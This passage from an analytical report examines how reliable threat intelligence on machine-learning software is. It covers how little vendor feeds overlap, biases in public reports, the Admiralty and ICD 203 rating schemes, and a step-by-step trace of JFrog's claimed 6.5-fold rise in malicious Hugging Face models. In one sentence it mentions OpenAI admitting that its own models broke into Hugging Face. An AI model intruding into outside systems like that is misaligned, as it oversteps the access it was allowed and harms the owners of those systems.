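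The new reporting duty also leaves out many of the people who know most about the harm, because it applies to a company that makes a poisoned product but not to one that installs it and has its passwords stolen. A criminal who uploads a malicious model to Hugging Face is also very unlikely to notify ENISA.

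## Research on the coverage and bias of threat reporting

Several research teams have studied threat intelligence by comparing sources and counting what public reports leave out. They found that each source covers only a small part of the attacks and public reports over-represent attacks on wealthy victims and attacks by well-known attackers. Where researchers could check a source's entries, most were correct. Nearly all of this work concerns ordinary hacking or software packages in general, so it only partly applies to machine-learning software.

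### How little the sources overlap

Security companies distribute many of their findings as feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) examined 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of malicious file hashes, some free and some paid, collected between December 2017 and July 2018. It compared each address feed with others that had the same purpose. Among feeds of computers that scan the internet for weak spots, 73% of addresses appeared in only one feed. The share was 88% for feeds of computers that guess passwords, and over 97% for feeds covering botnets, malware, exploits and spam. The file-hash feeds had almost no entries in common. Data from 2016 showed a similar pattern.

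Expensive feeds overlap just as little. In *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues studied two leading vendors in a market where a subscription costs roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The vendors' licences forbid customers to share the data, so one researcher worked as an intern at a company that subscribed to both. For the 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track, an average of 2.5% of file hashes, 2.8% of IP addresses and 4.0% of domain names appeared in both feeds. When both vendors listed an indicator, the slower one was on average more than a month behind.

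Such percentages depend heavily on how long the lists are. Across all groups, 13% of the first vendor's indicators also appeared in the second vendor's feed, but only 1.3% of the second vendor's indicators appeared in the first's. Both percentages are based on the same shared indicators, so the second list must have been about ten times as long as the first. Even if the second list had included every indicator on the first, the overlap would have been only about 10% of the second list.

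The evidence closest to machine-learning software comes from *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Zhou and colleagues gathered about 23,400 malicious packages from ten sources and found that 80% of the packages appeared in only one source. The largest overlap between two companies was 539 packages, out of 3,201 listed by Tianwen and 7,311 by Phylum. Academic collections overlapped more, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to academics reusing other people's finds, so the larger overlap does not mean those finds were better confirmed.

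So the older finding of low overlap holds for packages, but the 80% figure may not be accurate today. Zhou and colleagues collected many of the names by searching web pages for keywords and got only 179 packages from GitHub's advisory database, so they may have missed some overlap. GitHub and OpenSSF have since started to import each other's reports, so their lists probably overlap much more now, mostly because of the copying.

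### Error or partial views?

Suppose that two companies each list 100 malicious packages and have four in common. Perhaps most of the entries are mistakes, and the companies agree only on the few real cases. Or perhaps 2,500 malicious packages exist and each company found a different 100. Two independent searches would then be expected to share

100 × 100 ÷ 2,500 = 4 packages,

even if neither company had made a single mistake. This is capture-recapture in reverse. The overlap is the same in both cases, so it takes other evidence to tell them apart.

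| Check | Result if most entries are errors | Result if each list is a partial view |
|---|---|---|
| Experts inspect entries that only one source lists | Many are harmless | Nearly all are malicious |
| Researchers compare the lists with a much fuller record | Few entries appear in the record | Most entries appear, and the record has many more |

Li and colleagues could make the second check for scanning because they had access to a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that tries many of them in a few minutes is probably scanning the whole internet. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million such computers. It detected 85% of the addresses in the scanning feeds, but the feeds together contained less than 2% of the addresses it detected. Even among the most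 active scanners, the feeds covered only about 10%.

So the scanning feeds overlap little mostly because each sees only part of the scanning. The remaining 15% of addresses aren't necessarily errors, since a scanner aimed at a few chosen companies might never reach the telescope. But the feeds did contain some clear mistakes. In 13 of the 47 feeds, more than 1% of new addresses were unreachable at the time, though at least one feed may have included them on purpose. Another feed listed the address of GitHub's website.

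The file hashes are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues looked them up in VirusTotal, a file-scanning service. At least one antivirus product flagged 99.94% of the files in one feed, but only 12% of those in the largest feed, which came from Facebook's sharing platform. Half of the files in the Facebook feed were in VirusTotal, but no product flagged them. These could be errors or threats to Facebook users that antivirus companies don't look for, such as malicious browser extensions, and there was no fuller record available to determine which.

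Researchers have recently made the first kind of check for packages, although they inspected whole collections, not just the entries from a single source. For *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 7,787 npm package versions that research datasets or public advisories had labelled malicious, and rejected 1,367 (17.6%).

Could errors on this scale explain why 80% of packages had only one source? Assume that 17.6% of the packages that Zhou and colleagues collected were also mislabelled, and that every mislabelled package came from a single source. This is the most favourable case for the error explanation. Without those packages, the share with one source would be

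(80 − 17.6) ÷ (100 − 17.6) ≈ 76%.

Errors would therefore account for very little of the pattern. The assumption is reasonable because the two collections draw on several of the same sources, but the 17.6% is uncertain. The review took about 287 expert-hours, or just over two minutes per package. The experts looked mainly at code that two scanners had flagged, so they may have rejected some packages whose harmful code was elsewhere. A full check takes far longer. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025) put the time to annotate one malicious Python package at 75 to 120 minutes, or at least 1,488 working days for the collection of 9,536 packages it drew on.

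The error rate also differs between collections. *PyFEX* (2026) describes 112 harmless packages, 53 of which only printed text, in an established set of malicious Python packages. The 112 make up less than 4% of the set. Some mislabelling happens because PyPI often removes every version of a project when one is malicious, and collectors then label the clean versions malicious too.

Overlap can also be low because researchers count package names or file hashes. Lists of campaigns would overlap more. When a registry removes a malicious package, the attacker often uploads nearly the same code under a new name. Zhou and colleagues sorted 6,320 packages by similarity into 116 groups. Two companies that each catch a different copy have found the same campaign, but their lists share no entry. File hashes have the same problem because they change with every edit.

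A registry's own records could serve as a fuller list of malicious packages to compare with companies' reports. *SourceBroken* (2025), which studies a popularity score for packages, covers everything uploaded to PyPI over 80 days in late 2024. Of about 48,700 packages, 214 were malicious according to OpenSSF's repository and a private database of reports to PyPI. A researcher with access to that database could check how many of the 214 each company had listed, though the database contains only packages that somebody noticed and reported.

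### Who gets left out of public reports

A security company mainly sees attacks on its own customers, because much of its data comes from equipment and software on their networks. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of how well hacking groups can be told apart by their methods, notes that commercial feeds may describe some groups in more detail than public reports do, but often contain data from only one provider.

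The company then publishes only part of what it sees. Some details aren't safe to reveal. According to *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a survey of AI in threat intelligence, raw records of an attack contain the names and addresses of the victim's computers, and analysts remove sensitive information before sharing anything. Vendors also vet customers so that attackers can't easily find out they have been detected. These precautions are reasonable, but they withhold much of what an outsider would need to check a report.

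Commercial interest also affects which attacks are reported. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, in *A tale of two cybers*, argue that public reports are mainly advertising for paid services. They identified three things that make an attack worth publishing: a new technique, a prominent victim and a prominent attacker. They based this on earlier research, public statements and an interview with a threat analyst. Attacks on activists, journalists and charities usually lack at least two of the three. These victims have little money for security products, and their defences are so weak that old methods work.

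Maschmeyer and colleagues collected 629 public reports by companies and 71 by independent research centres, all from 2009 to 2018. Only 82 of the company reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 made it their main subject. Eight covered the use of commercial spyware against particular targets.

The 13% figure doesn't establish bias by itself, because nobody knows what share of all attacks is aimed at civil society. Comparing the reports on a single group with that group's targets is more convincing. APT28, a Russian military hacking group, appeared in 57 company reports, of which 15 (26%) mentioned civil society. Yet when SecureWorks counted the targets of one APT28 campaign, 36% were activists, journalists and similar people. Trend Micro's report on a different group listed the group's targets as government, healthcare, transport and technology, but the report's indicators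 included a domain called "tibetnews", which pointed to Tibetan activists whom the report didn't discuss.

Deibert, who wrote the paper with Maschmeyer, directs Citizen Lab, a university group that investigates attacks on civil society, and all three of the paper's case studies come from its reports. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that independent reports over-represent these attacks, just as company reports under-represent them.

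In the paid reports that Bouwman and colleagues examined, however, civil society was the third most common target sector, after government and finance. Perhaps vendors see these attacks and tell paying customers about them, but leave them out of their free reports. The bias would then come from what vendors choose to publish rather than from what they can see. But the two studies cover different sets of vendors, and the intern's company had bought only certain topics, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

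Public reports also concentrate on certain attackers. Of the 40 attributions in company reports on civil society, 35 named China, Russia or Iran. Independent reports also blamed governments such as those of Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. In CrowdStrike's breakdown of state-sponsored intrusions into technology companies, China, North Korea, Iran and Russia account for all of them. These countries may be the most active, but an American company with mostly Western customers would probably produce such a list even if they weren't.

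Recent research doesn't settle whether the neglect of civil society continues. In *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats*, Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,509 public reports from 2014 to 2023 on mostly state-linked groups. About half of the reports came from 15 publishers. The researchers found that attackers targeted governments and companies most, but one would expect that result whether or not the reports were biased. They rated 94% of the reports highly credible based on who published them. A publisher's good reputation is some evidence that its reports are accurate, but it can't correct for attacks that nobody wrote up.

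The same collection shows that trends in the number of reports can be misleading. It contains 207 reports for 2020 and only 74 for 2023, but one of its three source archives shrank from 226 reports to 21 over the same period. The fall therefore probably reflects the work of that archive's volunteers more than the activity of attackers.

Inconsistent names for hacking groups make these biases harder to measure. To compare the two vendors, Bouwman and colleagues used a public list to match the vendors' group names, but they could link only about 30% of the indicators to a group on the list. Any mistake in the list would have made the overlap between the vendors look smaller than it was.

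### What can be said for the companies

The best defence of commercial reports is that their writers see intrusions that academics can't. Fewer than 1% of the paid indicators that Bouwman and colleagues examined appeared in any of four large free feeds, so the vendors were at least not reselling public lists. After the Trivy attack, CrowdStrike saw intruders use stolen credentials within hours, because it was monitoring the victims' systems. Such an observation can be accurate even if the company published it for commercial reasons.

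Outsiders can also check published indicators, sometimes against the company's own account, as with the "tibetnews" domain. Customers with their own data can also test what vendors know. One bank told Bouwman and colleagues that it had asked four vendors about an attacker it was already dealing with. One vendor knew nothing, one was "totally wrong" and two were right. The bank repeated the test a few times and then chose the two that had been right. Few readers have an attacker in their own network to compare with a vendor's report, and they cannot check a report that gives no indicators, such as Google's May account of the LiteLLM attack.

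Reputation gives companies a reason to avoid mistakes, but mainly false alarms. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals, most of them in the Netherlands, who disliked feeds that wasted their analysts' time. One said that a paid source had "negative value" for this reason. The interviewees worried much less about attacks that a feed missed, and mostly judged vendors informally. One research manager described the method as "just a feeling of the analysts". A vendor may therefore lose customers if it raises many false alarms, but never hear a complaint if it misses most attacks. So a vendor's reputation is a better reason to believe what its report contains than to assume the report is complete.

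### What carries over to machine-learning software

Sources very probably overlap little on machine-learning packages too, because these packages are on PyPI with everything else and the same companies look for malware there. This is less certain for models, because the ten sources that Zhou and colleagues compared list software packages, not models. The three published counts of malicious OpenClaw skills would be a good test if the companies released the names, since anyone could then see how many skills they had in common.

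Anyone can download and scan a public model, so security vendors probably depend less on their customers to find malicious models than to find other attacks. They probably still depend on customers just as much to find victims. A student or hobbyist who loads a poisoned model at home probably has no contract with CrowdStrike or Mandiant, so threat reports may never cover the harm. This is the closest parallel to the neglect of civil society, but the studies above didn't test it.

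The preference for novelty is also likely to carry over, as is the value of specialists, who may find what general monitoring misses. *Helping hands* (Bouwman and Le Pochat, 2022) studied a large threat-sharing community during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing detection services had already flagged 58.4% of the domains on its blocklist, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. Teams that concentrate on model hubs may likewise find new threats, although an entry that nobody else has flagged could also be a mistake.

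Models are mislabelled too. In Ali and Case's test, 29% of the supposedly malicious files would have harmed nobody. This is a higher share than the 17.6% of npm packages that experts rejected, but the sample is much smaller and includes many researchers' experiments. Counting every removed repository as malicious could also cause errors, as it did with packages, because a hub may disable all of an account's repositories at once, including any harmless ones.

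Hugging Face can best judge whether the companies' lists differ because of errors or because each company sees only some of the models, since it knows which models it removed and why. Researchers could compare each company's list with those records to estimate how much the company misses. They would also need to inspect a random sample of the models that only one company lists, because a hub's records contain only models that somebody has already caught.

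## Rating a report step by step

A reputable company can be right about one thing and wrong about the next, so readers have to rate each statement as well as its source. Intelligence agencies have formal schemes for this, but experiments show that people who apply them often disagree, so the schemes are most useful as a reminder of what to ask.

### The Admiralty code

The Admiralty code, which NATO uses today, gives each piece of information a letter that rates its source and a number that rates the statement itself. According to SANS, a security training organization, the code came from the British Royal Navy's Admiralty, which needed to compare reports of the same observation that often arrived weeks or months apart.

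| Letter | Source | Number | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | No track record to judge by | 6 | Cannot be judged |

In *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, pangearesearch explains that a report marked B2 comes from a source with a strong record and fits other reporting, but nobody has independently confirmed it. The encyclopaedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability* gives the example of an illogical statement from a known liar, which would be rated E5.

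F means that the rater doesn't know how reliable the source is, and 6 means that the rater doesn't know whether the statement is true, so neither is the worst grade. An unknown researcher who reports a malicious model gets an F, but the statement can still earn a 1 if other people examine the file and find the same code. A reliable source can also be wrong. LiteLLM deserves at least a B on attacks against its own systems, yet it wrongly said that the March releases were online for only 40 minutes.

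The letter is harder to assign than the number because a source's reliability depends on the subject. FutureSearch was an excellent source on what happened to its engineer's laptop but was wrong about which security scanner had led to the attack. It is therefore better to choose a letter for each claim by asking whether the source was in a position to know it.

### Likelihood, confidence and sources

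Two directives from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, address matters that the Admiralty code leaves out. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) covers the quality of analysis, and ICD 206 covers citing sources. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) lists the five main standards in ICD 203: objectivity, independence from political considerations, timeliness, use of the available intelligence, and a set of "tradecraft" standards, which include the rules on likelihood and confidence.

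ICD 203 assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven phrases: "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "roughly even chance" (45–55%), "likely" (55–80%), "very likely" (80–95%) and "almost certain" (95–99%).

Confidence describes how good the evidence behind a judgement is, which is different from likelihood. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that it has an even chance of landing heads. Someone who has never seen the coin might also guess 50%, but with low confidence, and a few tosses could change their mind. ICD 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse the two.

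Security companies have borrowed the vocabulary of confidence levels, often without the definitions. These terms can make a weak judgement look careful, as when Tech Jack Solutions blamed Silver Fox for the fake OpenAI repository "with medium confidence".

Under ICD 203, analysts should also describe a source's access, motives, expertise and possible bias. ICD 206 requires citations and recommends a short summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, including which ones matter most to the conclusion. Few commercial threat reports contain such a summary, so the reader usually has to write one.

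### Do people apply the schemes consistently?

David Mandel, Daniel Irwin and colleagues tested the Admiralty code in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (2023), using two experiments with 25 and 27 professional intelligence analysts. Each analyst saw all 36 combinations of letter and number and estimated the probability that the information was accurate. The more the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1, the less the analysts agreed with one another and the less consistent each analyst was when rating the same combination again.

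This is a serious problem, because without conflicting pairs one scale would be enough. In practice, the letter and the number often match. *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) discusses older US Army research in which most ratings were matching pairs such as B2 and C3, which suggests that raters let one judgement decide the other.

Raters have had similar trouble with ICD 203. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* describes experiments testing whether people can use the directive to assess the reasoning in analytic reports. The reports dealt with artificial problems that contained all the information needed to solve them. In a related study, *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci and colleagues had 15 people rate 64 such reports. Individual ratings were unreliable despite training, but averages across several raters were reliable, and the researchers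 recommended at least three raters per report. Raters would probably agree less on real threat reports, because those leave out much of the evidence.

Consistent ratings could still be wrong. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) describes three tests that agencies have used: whether the analysis met the tradecraft standards, whether it turned out to be accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. Riehle finds all three imperfect. The accuracy of a threat report is hard to check because the truth seldom comes out as clearly as it did when OpenAI admitted that its own models had broken into Hugging Face.

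Irwin and Mandel argue that rigid scales hide subjective judgement instead of guiding it. They recommend that analysts give a numerical probability that the information is accurate, work more closely with the people who collected it, and rate it again when new information arrives. A reader of public reports can similarly write down a percentage and the date, and ask the company what it counted. It also helps if a colleague rates the claim before the two discuss it.

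### A procedure for readers

The following steps put these ideas in an order that suits reports about machine-learning software:

1. Write the claim as one sentence that could turn out to be false, including the period and the place it covers.
2. Place it on the six levels of claim, from a weakness to actual harm, and check whether the headline is on a higher level than the evidence.
3. Follow the citations back to the first-hand source.
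4. Work out what that source could see, and what it gains if people believe the claim.
5. Check the artefact, for example by comparing its hash. If the claim is a number, find out what the source counted and how many items it examined.
6. List other explanations, such as a proof of concept, a false alarm, growth of the hub or a more thorough search.
7. Look for confirmation from someone with different evidence.
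8. State a likelihood and a confidence level, and write down what would change them.

A reader has to trace a claim to its source before looking for confirmation, because otherwise they can't tell a second source from a copy of the first. Tracing the claim is also often the quickest way to settle the matter.

### Tracing the 6.5-fold rise

Papers from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, repeat the statistic that malicious models on hubs rose 6.5-fold in a year. The number comes from JFrog's *Software Supply Chain State of the Union 2025* (2025). The report's summary refers to a "6.5x increase in malicious models", while its main text says "roughly 6.5x" and specifies models uploaded to Hugging Face during 2024.

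The claim is therefore about one hub and rests on one company's count. JFrog found about 6.5 times as many malicious models uploaded to Hugging Face in 2024 as in 2023. (Taken literally, an *increase* of 6.5 times would mean 7.5 times as many, but people rarely use the phrase that way.) The claim belongs on the second level, malicious artefacts.

JFrog's marketing moved the claim up the levels. *Hunting malicious ML models*, an advertisement for a JFrog webinar, restated the claim as "ML model attacks increased 6.5x". Its title also advertises insights from "1.5M nefarious ML models", although the text explains that 1.5 million is the number of public models JFrog analysed, presumably nearly all harmless. In a press release, JFrog (2025) took the rise as a sign that models are "increasingly becoming a preferred attack vector". To show a preference, JFrog would have had to compare models with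 other attack routes, and its own report names npm as the worst ecosystem for malicious packages.

### What JFrog could see

A rating of B is fair for JFrog's own count of malicious files, because the company had worked with Hugging Face since 2023 and its researchers extract and read the code inside models.

JFrog also stood to gain commercially from reporting a dramatic rise in malicious models. On 4 March 2025, four weeks before the report came out, JFrog (2025) announced that Hugging Face would display results from JFrog's model scanner. The report then criticised existing scanners for false alarms and missed threats. This commercial interest doesn't make the 6.5 figure wrong, but it is a reason to ask for the numbers behind it.

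### The missing counts

JFrog did not publish its counts for 2023 or 2024, so the 6.5-fold rise could be from 2 models to 13 or from 200 to 1,300. If the counts were as low as 2 and 13, one person with a few test files could have produced most of the rise. A few accounts supplied more than half of the malicious models in Ali and Case's first scan.

The report also doesn't explain how JFrog counted. Its methodology section describes the accompanying survey of 1,402 professionals in detail, including the number from each country, but covers the security research in a few lines about public data and "proprietary analysis". Elsewhere in the report, JFrog warns that a backlog at the US vulnerability database distorts comparisons between years, but it gives no such warning about the malicious models.

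It is also unclear what qualified as malicious, since JFrog uses the word broadly. It has described a model, transfo-xl, that downloads a second, harmful model when it loads, and the pair could reasonably be counted as one malicious model or two. According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, the company's verdicts don't always match Hugging Face's warnings, so nobody can reconstruct the count from the labels on the hub.

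The report's only Hugging Face example is the family of reverse-shell models that JFrog found in February 2024. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that many of the models flagged then, including goober2, apparently came from KREONET, a South Korean research network, and that security researchers may have made them. Some of the rise in 2024 may therefore have come from experiments.

A year later, JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) gave an absolute number, 495 malicious models in 2025, but this doesn't help with the earlier comparison between 2023 and 2024. The report printed the previous year's counts for npm, RubyGems and NuGet beside the new ones, but gave none for Hugging Face, which had "entered the tracked set for the first time". If JFrog only began tracking the hub systematically for this report, the earlier comparison must have been based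 on something less systematic.

If all 495 were among the 1.4 million models added in 2025, the rate was about 35 per 100,000. Ali and Case found a similar rate in 2026, 44 per 100,000, and many of those they counted were proofs of concept. So 495 is believable as a count of files that do something suspicious, but it isn't a count of attacks.

### How much of the rise was growth of the hub?

Hugging Face was growing very fast, so the number of malicious models would have risen even if their share of uploads had stayed the same. JFrog counted 345,279 new models and datasets in 2023 and 1,003,606 in 2024:

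1,003,606 ÷ 345,279 ≈ 2.9

6.5 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 2.2

On these numbers, the share of uploads that JFrog found malicious a little more than doubled, which is a large increase but much less alarming than a 6.5-fold one.

Even this result is uncertain, because JFrog's figures for the hub's growth are inconsistent. The webinar advertisement says the number of models tripled in 2024, which fits the calculation. But the 2026 report describes that year's growth as "roughly 4x", without explaining the difference. With fourfold growth, the malicious share would have risen by a factor of only 6.5 ÷ 4 ≈ 1.6.

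### A more thorough search

The rest of the rise could come from better detection. Asaf Karas, chief technology officer of JFrog's security division, said in the March 2025 announcement that finding malicious models in early 2024 had "prompted us to dedicate more of our security experts" to scanning Hugging Face. So JFrog searched harder during the year for which it reported the rise.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that JFrog caught 40% of malicious models in 2023 and 90% in 2024, and that the malicious share of uploads didn't change at all. The count would still have risen by a factor of

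2.9 × (90 ÷ 40) ≈ 6.5.

Nobody has published JFrog's recall for either year, so the true effect could be much smaller. Rescanning the 2023 uploads with JFrog's 2024 methods would remove the effect, except for models that Hugging Face had since deleted, but the report doesn't mention a rescan.

Protect AI's rewards for researchers may have contributed too, by encouraging people to upload test models in the last months of 2024.

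### How one source becomes many

Circular reporting occurs when several reports seem to confirm one another but rest on the same source. The 6.5-fold claim is an example. SiliconANGLE (2025) repeated the figure the day JFrog's report came out, and SC Media's *Cyber threats against software supply chain fueled by AI* then summarised SiliconANGLE's article. Techzine called the increase "enormous", and KBI.Media's *JFrog Enables Trusted AI* reprinted the press release. None of them added a count or a second scan.

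Copying can also introduce errors. One copy of JFrog's press release has "5x" where KBI.Media's has "6.5x", probably because the "6." was dropped. Someone who found both might mistake them for separate estimates that roughly agree.

Counting copied reports as separate evidence makes a claim seem more certain than it is. Suppose a reader starts out thinking a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source with its own evidence is three times as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Five independent reports would raise them to 3⁵ = 243 to 1, or over 99%. But if four of the five copied the other one without checking it, the odds are still only 3 to 1.

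Nobody in such a chain needs to be dishonest. Each writer cites the most convenient page, and a later writer may cite that page without reading the original source. Writers also tend to drop words like "roughly" because they make a sentence less quotable.

Some of the Cloud Security Alliance papers carry notices that AI tools helped to write them and that they had no formal review. These notices are useful because they give readers a reason to check the numbers elsewhere. AI assistance probably makes circular reporting easier, because a language model that searches the web for a statistic will find the most repeated one and can copy it into a new paper faster than a person in a hurry could.

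The reported rise has only a little independent confirmation. The separate scan by Zhao and colleagues also found evidence of a rise in early 2024, but that evidence was weak and doesn't show how large the rise was.

### The rating before and after

Tracing the statistic back shows that it combines several claims, which deserve different ratings, and that its appearances in JFrog's report, two news articles and a Cloud Security Alliance paper are not independent confirmation. A reader who saw it in all four places without tracing it might well have rated it B1 (a usually reliable source, confirmed by others).

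| Version of the claim | Rating | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog's count rose about 6.5-fold | B2 | Very likely | Moderate |
| More malicious models were uploaded in 2024 than in 2023 | B2 | Very likely | Moderate |
| The malicious share of uploads rose | B3 | Likely | Low |
| The true number of malicious models rose about 6.5-fold | B3 | Unlikely | Low |
| Attacks on users rose 6.5-fold | B6 | Cannot be judged | None |

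"Unlikely" in the fourth row means that 6.5 would be right only if the count matched reality rather closely despite the changing search effort. The true figure could be higher or lower, so the rating doesn't mean that the true rise was small.

JFrog could settle much of this by publishing the two counts with the models' names and upload dates. Rescanning both years with one method would be better still, if the rescan included models the hub had since removed. If the malicious share still doubled with researchers' experiments excluded, the third claim's rating would change to "very likely".

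None of these versions measures danger. JFrog itself calls package count "the least useful measure of supply chain risk". It cites a campaign of about 80,000 npm packages that did users no direct harm, and another in which eight packages leaked 83,000 secrets.

### Six other claims

The ratings below come from the same procedure. They are judgements, and another careful reader might place some one step higher or lower. The letter in each rating refers to whoever made the claim in the form shown.

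| Claim | Made by | Rating | Likelihood | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned LiteLLM releases of March 2026 were online for about 40 minutes | LiteLLM | B5 | Almost no chance | PyPI recorded two and a half hours, and FutureSearch downloaded a copy after the supposed quarantine. |
| The Qwen2 impostors mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines | Pluto Security | B2 | Very likely | The wallet and nine machines fit, but outsiders can't check who owned the machines. |
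| Poisoned GGUF models had more than 2,400 victims | malspark | F5 | Very unlikely | The number counts downloads, and nobody has identified a victim. |
| TeamPCP worked with ransomware groups | Google | B1 | Very likely | CrowdStrike saw ransomware follow the group's attacks, using data from different customers. |
| AI infrastructure was the target in 58% of attacks | An online summary of CrowdStrike's findings | F5 | Very unlikely | The 58% describes who the state-sponsored intruders were, not what they wanted. |
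| About 1 in 100,000 new Hugging Face models is real-world malware | Ali and Case | B3 | Roughly even chance | The estimate rests on four models, and the scanner may have missed others. |
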